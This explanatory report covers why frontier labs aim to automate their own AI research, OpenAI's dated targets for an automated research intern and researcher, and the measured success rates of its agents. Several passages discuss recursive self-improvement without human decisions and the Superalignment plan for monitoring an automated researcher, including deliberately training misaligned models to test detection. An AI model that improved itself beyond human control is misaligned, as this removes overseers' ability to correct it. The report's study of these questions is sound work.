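# Why leading AI companies aim to automate their own research first

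## What does it mean for an AI company to automate its own research?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. These companies sell chat assistants, coding tools and direct access to their models, but much of their staff's work is making the next model better. A lab automates its own research when it gradually hands that work to the models it already has.

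*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, uses "AI R&D" for any scientific or engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems. Much of this work is more tedious than the word "research" suggests. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a grind for small and medium-sized gains from changes such as an adjustment to the model's architecture, a better dataset or faster training software. He cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that these gains together let a lab get roughly four times as much out of the same computing power each year.

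### One improvement, from hunch to finished model

Training a model has roughly two stages. First, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Then, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as maths problems or coding jobs, and the training software strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a researcher suspects that the second stage wastes computing power on problems the model already solves every time, and that leaving them out would give a better model for the same money. That idea has to go through many steps before it changes a product.

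Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research and development into more than sixty tasks in six phases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, borrowed this method from economists, who study automation by breaking a job into tasks and looking at each one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same six phases to sort the work that the company's researchers give to AI.

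The work starts with *decide*. A lab has more ideas than it has chips to test them on, so somebody has to judge whether this one deserves people's time and a share of the machines. In *design*, the researcher turns the suspicion into an experiment, choosing how often the model must solve a problem before it counts as too easy, how large a model to test, and what result would settle the matter. *Build* covers the datasets and the code that finds and drops the easy problems. *Run* covers the training itself, first on a small model and later on bigger ones. Epoch AI also includes in *run* rescuing training runs that go wrong, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service to customers stable. In *analyze*, the researcher works out whether the gain is real or noise, and whether the model got worse at something else. *Communicate* means writing up the result and debating it with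 colleagues. It leads back to *decide*, since somebody must now choose whether the change goes into the training run for the next big model.

OpenAI points out that a failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole loop. For example, a bug that ruins a test run can prevent the company from learning whether a clever way of dropping easy problems works.

Final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, take up surprisingly little of its research computing budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for other work, such as experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. Two much smaller Chinese companies show a similar pattern, with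 final runs making up about 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. These figures cover only three companies and measure money rather than calculations performed, but they suggest that a lab automating its research is mostly automating the trial and error by which people find out what works.

Some parts of AI research look easier to automate than others. Toner and colleagues divide the work between research engineers, who write the code, watch the experiments and fix the bugs, and research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing power. The researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be automated first and thought generating ideas would be harder. But Ball notes that OpenAI gives its people the single title "Member of the Technical Staff" because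 research and engineering so often overlap.

### Degrees of automation

People who argue about whether AI research "is automated" often mean different things by it. It helps to ask which part of the work humans no longer do.

A tool that suggests code automates typing and some looking things up. The researcher in the example would begin writing the filter for easy problems, the tool would offer the next few lines, and the researcher would accept or reject them. A person still chooses every step and reads every result. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. A tool like this scores a 1 or a 2.

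An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor, with little supervision. The researcher can now ask an agent for the whole filter, or for the reason last night's run crashed, and come back to finished work. The researcher no longer carries out the task but still defines it, checks the result and fits it together with everything else, which puts the agent at about 3 or 4 on Epoch AI's scale. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is at this level. OpenAI defines it as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

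A system that runs projects would need only an aim, such as "make reinforcement learning cheaper without losing quality". It would come up with the filter for easy problems and rival ideas, test them, abandon the failures and report on what worked. People would still choose the projects and have the final say over results, but they would no longer choose each experiment or interpret the last one. Such a system is roughly what OpenAI means by an "automated AI researcher", its goal for March 2028. Early in 2026, Ball thought that models were still unreliable at experiments lasting several days and often could not produce interesting hypotheses at all. Ball also doubted that this mattered as much as it seems to, because a good human researcher with many automated juniors could test far more ideas than before.

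Under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems would build better successors, which would do the same, with no need for human contribution. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Under full RSI, people would no longer make those decisions, or at least would not need to. This prospect alarms many safety experts, who fear that AI systems would improve faster than anyone's ability to control them (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full RSI safely.

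A lab may reach these degrees at different times for different tasks. Its models may write nearly all the code while people make nearly all the decisions, so a high score on *build* is poor evidence of a high score on *decide*. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the bottleneck. Rating each task separately at least shows which work people still do.

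### Two claims on the same chips

Everything above runs on AI chips, and the labs can't buy as many as they need. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's expected capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion and concluded that even this would not buy enough computing power to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone.

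The AI industry calls computing power "compute". Research compute is what a lab uses for experiments, training and its own research agents. Customer compute is what it uses to run models for outside users, whether or not they pay. Chip time used to answer customers' questions is not available for experiments.

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, discussed this trade-off in a May 2026 podcast interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. Rao said the company uses its chips to develop models, speed up its own staff, and serve customers. Anthropic reserves a minimum for model development, even when that makes customers harder to serve. Rao also said that if employees stopped using the company's models, the freed chips could serve billions of dollars' worth of customer demand. Internal use therefore costs Anthropic potential revenue,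 though some of that use speeds up product work rather than research.

The two pools aren't perfectly interchangeable either. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says a lab may be unable to move the capacity used for those sales to research.

Automating research increases competition for chips. An automated researcher is a running model, so it needs chips to operate as well as for its experiments, whereas a human researcher needs them only for experiments.

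### Using a model without releasing it

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that made it, whether or not outsiders can use it. Internal deployment and public release can be months apart, and research automation depends only on internal deployment. Toner and colleagues found that researchers at frontier labs often start working with new models before the public sees them, and Rao said that Anthropic's internal work sometimes runs on models the company hasn't released.

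A lab could get most of the benefit of an excellent research system without selling it to anybody, and without many people noticing. The workshop's participants disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up is, but Toner and colleagues warn that one could happen inside the companies with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them.

### From Good's argument to a business plan

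The idea is much older than the companies. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in the essay *Technological Singularity*, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

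Good's date was wrong, and his argument has a gap. His definition implies that the machine could design a better machine, but not that an explosion would follow. An explosion requires each generation to find the next improvement quickly enough to keep the process going, and improvements might get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. Sixty years later, this is still the main dispute. Toner and colleagues report no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as labs automate more of the work.

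For decades, mostly theorists discussed recursive self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a short history from DeepLearning.AI, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with making it a central worry of AI safety research in the 2000s and 2010s, and says that language models able to write code then brought it into the mainstream. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set target dates for automating research. A year later, Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core business plan in that filing.

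Good's machine is better than people at everything, including designing machines. The labs are instead aiming for systems that can design machines before they can do everything else.

### Why the order matters

A lab's own research seems an odd place to start automating work. Ball put the workforce of each frontier lab in the single-digit thousands, a negligible market next to the world's accountants, lawyers, salespeople and call-centre staff. A company that wanted to replace as much paid work as possible would presumably begin with those larger occupations. Why might a lab start with its own researchers instead?

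One possible reason is convenience. Toner and colleagues observe that lab staff know their models' strengths and weaknesses unusually well, and that AI research is the work already at hand when they build and test new systems. The more ambitious reason is the compounding argument that the first company to automate its research improves faster and so pulls further ahead. The revenue companies could earn by using the same chips to serve customers weighs against both reasons.

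Which work AI companies automate first matters a good deal for forecasts of how soon AI will transform the economy. If they automate work roughly in order of what customers will pay for, then hiring, wages and business adoption should give a fair idea of how far automation has progressed. If they automate research first, those figures could look unremarkable until much better systems arrive. Epoch AI complains that forecasters mostly extend trends in things that are easy to count, such as computing power or the length of task a model can complete, when many of them want to know how close AI is to doing AI research.

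Even a fully automated lab might not transform much else straight away. Some of the workshop's participants thought it obvious that a system good enough to do AI research would be good at most other things. Others expected it to need a lot of costly data from each new field. They disagreed partly about sample efficiency, meaning how much data a system needs to learn a new task, and partly about how many fields depend on slow trial and error, where even the cleverest researcher can't design the next experiment until the last one is finished. Forecasting economic change therefore requires separate estimates of when the labs will automate their research and how long other work will take to follow.

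## What has OpenAI said it will build, and by when?

OpenAI said in an October 2025 livestream that it aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. In July 2023, it had already announced a narrower automated researcher for safety research, under a plan that required the system to be mostly ready by mid-2026.

### The Superalignment plan

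*Introducing Superalignment* (2023), by OpenAI's Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, proposed building a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and running it on vast amounts of computing power. Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual methods at the time depended on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are. OpenAI had no solution to this problem and proposed that the automated researcher do most of the work of finding one.

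Much of the plan dealt with checking such a researcher, because people would need good grounds to trust it. Other AI systems would help evaluate work that people found hard to evaluate. Automated searches would look for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Staff would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them. Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist at the time, led the new team with Leike. OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The company called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success wasn't guaranteed.

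The four-year deadline was for solving the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people, and the automated researcher had to come sooner. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike called the automated researcher an "instrumental goal". He said that after two years the team would want to know which techniques could make the system trustworthy, and after three the team would want to be mostly done building it, leaving a year to use it. This schedule depended on the underlying models being good enough. The team had tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found it not very useful. If progress stayed slow, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent.

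Leike also put a number on "automated", which OpenAI has rarely done since. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, because the team would then get ten, a hundred or even a thousand times as much research done. If AI does a share *s* of the work and people do the rest, the same people can support 1/(1 − *s*) times as much research. That is ten times as much at 90%, a hundred at 99% and a thousand at 99.9%. The formula overstates the gain, since it assumes that the AI's share takes none of people's time and that the remaining tasks are no slower than the others. But it does explain why Leike cared about the last few per cent, since going from 90% to 99% multiplies the amount of research by ten, just as going from zero to 90% does.

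The design was more cautious than OpenAI's later one. Leike didn't think the system needed long-term goals. It could do many small, self-contained jobs, such as writing the code for an experiment or suggesting what to try after a finished paper, and the team would piece the results together. This might make the system less capable, but Leike accepted that because it only had to be useful and trustworthy and would never have to compete in a market. He also expected the wider field to automate ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments, without his team's help. The team would concentrate on problems specific to alignment, including deciding which experiments were worth running.

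The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it had begun integrating the work more deeply into its research teams weeks earlier.

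Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to the promised share. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Most of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Altman came back. One said it had existed from the start. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

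One of Kahn's sources added that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the chips every year, 5% a year for four years, or almost nothing until the fourth year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI hadn't strictly broken its pledge by May 2024, although closing the team made that interpretation hard to take seriously. Although the pledge specified a percentage and a period, outsiders couldn't tell in any given year whether OpenAI was keeping it.

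### Two dates on a livestream

OpenAI returned to the idea on 28 October 2025, the day it announced its new corporate structure. This time, OpenAI planned for the automated researcher to work on AI in general, with alignment as one of its uses. In the transcript, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, each give both dates in somewhat different words.

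Pachocki said OpenAI was taking the unusual step of sharing its "internal goals", and warned that it "may be quite wrong" about the dates. By September 2026, the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of computing power. After that, it aimed for a system that could complete larger research projects autonomously, and "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

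Altman was more cautious. "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," he said, but he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Answering viewers' questions later, he said OpenAI had a "realistic shot" at a very important step forward by the first date and called the 2028 target "our intention, our goal". In a post on X about the announcement, he wrote that the company might "totally fail". He also wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, which no one had mentioned on the livestream.

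Neither man promised to meet these dates. OpenAI said it was organising its work around them as targets, and neither speaker gave a probability of hitting them. Altman's word "plausible" is vague, since people use it for anything from an outside chance to a good bet. Some of the press coverage sounded more certain than the speakers had. The Information, a technology news site, called Pachocki's statement a "very specific prediction", and Harvey (2025) put full automation in the headline, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. Engadget kept Altman's "plausible" when it looked back on the announcement a year later in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*.

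Altman's main reason for publishing internal targets that OpenAI might miss was that the possible effects were large enough for the public to have an interest in knowing the company's plans. He gave another reason when a viewer asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The term usually means AI about as capable as a person at most intellectual work, but Altman thought it had become hopelessly overloaded. He thought it more useful to name a date for an automated AI researcher "and define what that means" than to look for a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone. Pachocki said that AGI now looked to him like a transition lasting some years rather than a single moment.

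That argument is reasonable if a definition follows, but OpenAI mostly didn't give one during the livestream. Pachocki measured models by how long a person would need to do the hardest tasks they can do. He put the models of October 2025 at about five hours, citing their performance at contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition for school students. But he didn't say how many hours a model would need to reach to count as an intern or a researcher.

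### What separates an intern from a researcher

Pachocki came closer to a definition in April 2026, in the podcast interview *OpenAI’s Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code* (2026). When the host asked how OpenAI would know that it had built its intern, Pachocki said he would tell an intern from a full researcher by how long it could work mostly on its own, or by how specific its instructions had to be. He didn't expect any system that year to take an order like "go improve your model capability" or "go solve alignment" and carry it out, though OpenAI might get there at some point. But he thought OpenAI had most of the pieces for a system that could take a particular idea for improving a model, or for running an evaluation differently, and needed to put them together.

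Pachocki thinks the difficulty of long tasks and the difficulty of vague ones largely coincide, although an agent might spend a week on a precisely specified piece of code or answer a very open question in ten minutes. Even when a problem has a clear final answer, if it takes a year to solve, what to do on the first day is an open question. The system has to judge whether a half-finished line of work is any good without a final result to check it against. If he is right, models that can work alone for much longer will also have much of the judgement that research needs, which makes task duration a better measure than it first appears.

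Pachocki also expected the intern to develop fairly continuously from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which by then wrote most of the company's code. Codex would work more autonomously and for longer at a time, with no obvious day on which it became an intern. That is probably a realistic picture of how the technology develops, but it leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom to decide when to say it has built the intern.

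In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human research intern for most tasks. Unlike the official definition, this compares the model with a person. It is also one researcher's preference, and it covers most tasks rather than all of them.

OpenAI published its official definition, which covers tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", in September 2026, in the same post in which it said it had reached the goal. The definition is more exact than anything from the livestream in that it gives a length of time, but it also requires less. The interns Pachocki described in October 2025 were supposed to "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers, whereas the later definition covers only what the system can do, not its effect on the research, and sets no success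 rate. OpenAI did argue in the same post that agents were speeding up its work, but it didn't make that part of the definition.

OpenAI's wording for March 2028 also changed. The livestream's "fully automated AI researcher" sounds like a replacement for a person. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan for the company, that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with its own researchers. In September, the company described an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" to make progress on alignment and on deep learning, the technology behind today's AI models.

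This may be a retreat, but the June sentence is a forecast of how much of the research AI will be doing by then, not a description of the system OpenAI wants to build. A lab could have an excellent automated researcher and still leave half of its research to people, because it lacked the chips to run enough copies or didn't trust the results. The plan still includes the goal to "build an automated AI researcher", and OpenAI repeated the March 2028 date three months later.

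Fortune described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions, which none of OpenAI's own definitions include. On the livestream, Pachocki said that humans would still choose which pursuits to follow, and the June plan likewise gives people the long-term role of deciding what is worth doing. But a system told to "make training cheaper" would have to come up with many questions of its own, so Fortune's description might turn out to be fair for everything below the overall aim.

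### First among three goals

On the livestream, Altman called the automated researcher "the core thrust of our research program". Research was one of three parts of the company, alongside products and infrastructure. In March 2026, an interview in MIT Technology Review called the automated researcher OpenAI's "North Star". The June plan then put it first among three goals for the whole company.

*An Alien Mind*, a September essay by Pachocki (2026), is the fullest statement and lists three "north stars". The first is to get through the next period of AI progress by building an automated AI researcher, working with it on alignment, and finding ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself. The second is to deliver the scientific progress and economic growth that very intelligent machines make possible, and the third is to give everyone a personal AGI. Pachocki calls the first "by far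 the most urgent" and devotes the essay to it.

Elsewhere in the essay, Pachocki says he believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it concentrated on that. It doesn't make this a priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more pressing. Giving up that progress is better evidence of urgency than a chief scientist calling research urgent, which is to be expected.

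OpenAI had used mathematics to guide its work for years. Pachocki said on the April podcast that it suited the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It is easier to tell whether a model has solved a maths problem than whether it has written good software, and there is no limit to how hard the problems can get. For a long time OpenAI's models failed at problems that clever teenagers could do, so the next target was always obvious. By April they had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and were making progress on research problems. Pachocki still saw some value in mathematics because he thought that getting better at it also helps with AI research. But he said the company was now very focused on models useful in the real world, "especially for research but also for other economically valuable activities".

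That last phrase fairly summarizes OpenAI's stated order, with research first and the rest of the economy later. The remark about mathematics supports only part of this. It shows that OpenAI prioritizes AI research over research in mathematics, which brings prestige but presumably little revenue. It doesn't show that OpenAI would prioritize AI research over ChatGPT or sales of coding tools, where doing so would mean giving up money.

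In the essay, Pachocki, OpenAI's head of research, also gives a competitive reason for building an automated researcher. He writes that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He adds that greatly speeding up the field may not be the right choice for researchers collectively, especially in the short term.

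### What would count as success in March 2028?

Based on OpenAI's statements taken together, the 2028 system has to carry out larger research projects mostly on its own, with less detailed instructions than an intern needs, and contribute to both deep learning and alignment. People may still supervise it, and it doesn't have to achieve full recursive self-improvement.

Pachocki's measure, the length of task a model can complete, gives a rough sense of how far OpenAI has to go. If "a few days" means three working days, or 24 hours, then task length grew about fivefold in the eleven months after he put it at five hours. At that rate, it would reach around 300 hours after another eighteen months, or roughly two months of one person's work. Many people would call that a larger research project. The calculation is fragile, though, because the five hours came from programming contests and the few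 days from research tasks, and OpenAI attached no success rate to the few days. Research also involves delays that contests don't, such as waiting for a training run to finish.

OpenAI hasn't said how large a project the system must complete, how often it must succeed, or how much people can correct it while it still counts as working "autonomously". It hasn't said whether one impressive project would be enough or whether the system must work routinely across the research organisation. It also hasn't said whether the system must cost less than the people whose work it does, or whether anyone outside the company will check that it meets the goal.

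The largest gap is probably that OpenAI hasn't specified what share of research AI has to do. If "a significant fraction" means half, then by Leike's arithmetic the same staff could get twice as much research done, which would be a big gain for any company but hardly an intelligence explosion. If AI did 99% of the research, the figure Leike uses, they could get a hundred times as much done. OpenAI could fairly claim to have an automated AI researcher in either case, but the consequences for its rivals and everyone else would be very different.

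A missed date would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI says it will slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. The researcher could be late because the models fell short or because the company held them back. When Filan asked Leike in 2023 what would happen if his team missed its deadline, Leike said the team would have to tell the public it hadn't achieved its goal. OpenAI has not yet published a test for whether the researcher meets the March 2028 goal.

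## Did OpenAI reach its September 2026 target?

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. It had set that month as its target almost a year earlier. It made the announcement in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, a report on how its researchers had used agents since January, and based the claim on "our measurements". The measurements leave little doubt that researchers had handed agents a lot of work. They are much weaker evidence that agents could finish work that takes a person several days, which is the most demanding part of OpenAI's definition of an intern.

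### Agent hours and token bills

In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. To get this figure, OpenAI added up the time its agents spent running, converted it into eight-hour days and compared it with the staff's working time. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the staff's.

If 100 researchers each work an eight-hour day, a ratio of 3.1 means their agents run for a total of 2,480 hours. An agent that spends eight hours making no progress still adds one workday to the total, and four agents attempting the same repair for a day add four. A faster model could lower the ratio by finishing the same job sooner. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, warned that week against concluding that research had become three times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is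 Here* similarly distinguished how much work OpenAI gives its agents from how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also uses the number commercially, quoting it in *The work now within reach*, an essay about what customers can do with its products.

OpenAI's other main measure of usage is the price of inference, which means running a trained model. Companies charge for inference by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. OpenAI ranked its researchers by how much they used agents and priced that use at what an outside customer would pay. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. *OpenAI, 자동화 연구 인턴 목표 달성 발표와 함께 공개한 사내 측정치* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, gives the median as zero in the first week of January.

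At 250 working days a year, $600 a day comes to $150,000. This suggests that agents had become part of an ordinary researcher's day, although OpenAI's actual cost was different because it doesn't pay its own list prices. Because of the gap between the median and the heaviest users, an average such as 3.1 may describe few people's work well. "Researcher" here covers anyone in the research organisation, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.

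OpenAI published a follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, on 18 November. Spending had kept growing, and the October figures were $2,400 at the median and $23,000 at the 90th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers' activity was only one possible cause. Researchers had also moved to more expensive models, and the models' behaviour and the software around them had changed, so a bill four times as large doesn't mean that agents did four times as much work.

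Usage figures are more useful for comparing research with other jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists, found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase for the company's legal staff was 13-fold. At least inside OpenAI, agents seem to have spread faster in research than in other jobs. This may be less because of strategy than because researchers write code, which OpenAI originally designed these agents to do.

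### From more experiments to better models

Code and experiments are measures of activity, which is one step closer than inputs such as tokens and agent hours to a lab's goal of building a better model or training one more cheaply. OpenAI reported that its researchers were contributing code faster. By its count, experiments per active experimenter were also higher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, even though OpenAI had paused some of its training for part of the summer.

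OpenAI notes that this rise coincided with growing use of Codex, but also that the company had far more computing power than in 2025. The extra computing power would presumably have led to more experiments even without agents. A pointless experiment also counts as much as a decisive one, and agents make pointless experiments easier to run.

The fall in requests for help is more persuasive, though it measures something narrower. OpenAI found fewer new posts per day in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support. To the company's knowledge, the questions hadn't moved to another channel staffed by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance decline, and one stopped holding them. People don't usually stop asking for help unless they've found it elsewhere, so this is reasonable evidence that agents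 save time for both researchers and the colleagues they would have asked. However, better documentation or more stable software could have had the same effect, and OpenAI calls part of this evidence anecdotal.

Faster coding and more experiments don't speed up overall progress by the same amount. Suppose that writing code and fixing crashes takes up half of a research project, and that agents make this half ten times as fast. The project then takes 55% as long, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it twice as fast, because the researcher would still have to choose the idea, wait for the training run and work out what the result meant. OpenAI doubts that overall progress will keep up with its metrics, and adds that computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

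The November follow-up sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The outputs are lines of code changed, research experiments and an index of model capability. The first two seem more like means than results, since no lab wants code or experiments for their own sake. The capability index measures a result, but it could rise because OpenAI bought more chips or hired better people, so it can't by itself show how much the agents contributed.

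A survey in the same follow-up comes closer to valuing that contribution. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in EconoTimes' account, 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done. The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. Both figures probably overstate the gain for a whole team, because a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its progress, especially when everyone is waiting for the same chips. The trade was also hypothetical. A gain of this size would still be valuable, but it is well below what a reader might expect from 3.1 agent-workdays.

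OpenAI also interviewed researchers about where ideas had come from. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the first stage of training. The Rundown AI adds that interviewees still complained of poor research judgment and "AI slop", although one had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are recollections about a small number of ideas, but they concern results, and the GPT-6.2 Astra example is the best sign so far that agents had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour.

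### How often the agents succeeded

OpenAI also checked whether agents finished what researchers asked them to do, which the earlier measures don't show. It had another AI agent classify a random 2% of conversations from January to July, estimating how long each task would have taken a person and whether the attempt had succeeded. Success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But OpenAI also found that agents needed "significant human steering", particularly on harder tasks. In the last six months of the data, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

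This method has weaknesses. An AI system estimated both the difficulty and the outcome of the tasks. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the most open-ended research, where it may take weeks to learn whether an idea was good. Researchers choose what to delegate, and they may have become better at choosing work that agents can do.

The November follow-up used a revised method and counted only successes without human intervention. EconoTimes reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI again cautioned that changes in what researchers delegated might explain part of the increase. But a near-tripling in seven months on the longer tasks would be hard to explain by those changes alone.

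The rates also differed between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when they wrote code for running and serving models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported the second number as a 75% failure rate, which is a little harsh because the 75% would include tasks that the agent completed after a person stepped in.

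The main problem with using these results to judge the target is that the tasks are too short. In the September report, OpenAI's discussion of success stops at tasks of four to eight hours, or at most one working day, while "a few days" is several times as long.

The November figures allow a rough guess at how often agents would complete a three-day task without help. In October, their success rate was about a quarter lower on tasks lasting four to eight hours than on those lasting two to four. If it fell by the same proportion with each further doubling in length, agents would succeed on about 27% of tasks lasting eight to sixteen hours and 20% of those lasting sixteen to thirty-two, which includes three working days. A more pessimistic method treats three days as four six-hour tasks in a row, all of which must succeed, and gives less than 2%. OpenAI's data fit the slower decline better,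 since the pessimistic method would have given about 21% for the four-to-eight-hour tasks and the agents managed 35%. But researchers may only delegate long tasks that look unusually suitable, and the pattern could stop holding well before three days.

The writer Ramez Naam got a much lower figure from the same follow-up by requiring greater reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extended results from METR, an independent evaluator that measures the length of task AI models can complete at a given success rate on its benchmarks. He estimated that the best models of early September could complete 26.7-hour tasks at 80% success. That is slightly more than three working days, so by this measure OpenAI had more than met its intern target. But Naam puts the figure at 133 times the equivalent estimate from OpenAI's own research work, so that estimate would be about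 twelve minutes.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. People who write benchmarks choose tasks with a clear solution, whereas a busy researcher may ask for something vague or impossible. Eighty per cent is also a high standard that OpenAI never set. Still, the difference is so large that good benchmark results can't replace evidence about multi-day research inside a lab.

### The definition, clause by clause

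OpenAI's intern has to "carry out well-defined research tasks", and there is good evidence that OpenAI's agents do this. OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research and found that code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, though high-level planning still made up a minimal share. Much of this work is engineering, which still counts as AI research.

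The small share of tokens spent on planning doesn't count against the claim, because an intern isn't supposed to set the research agenda. That share is also a poor measure of how much planning agents do. Deciding to abandon a project might take one paragraph, while the code for the next takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a tiny share of anyone's tokens.

The intern also clearly works "under human direction", since people still make the main research decisions at OpenAI. Frequent interventions on longer tasks are consistent with this, because human interns need help too. The amount of help matters, since an intern who often needs rescuing may not save anyone time, but OpenAI's count of tasks with "1 or more interventions" doesn't distinguish a short hint from a complete rescue.

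For tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", OpenAI made a claim that its measurements support, but the body of its report gives no success rate. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request for work that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. But that figure covers requests from the general public, whether or not Codex completed the work.

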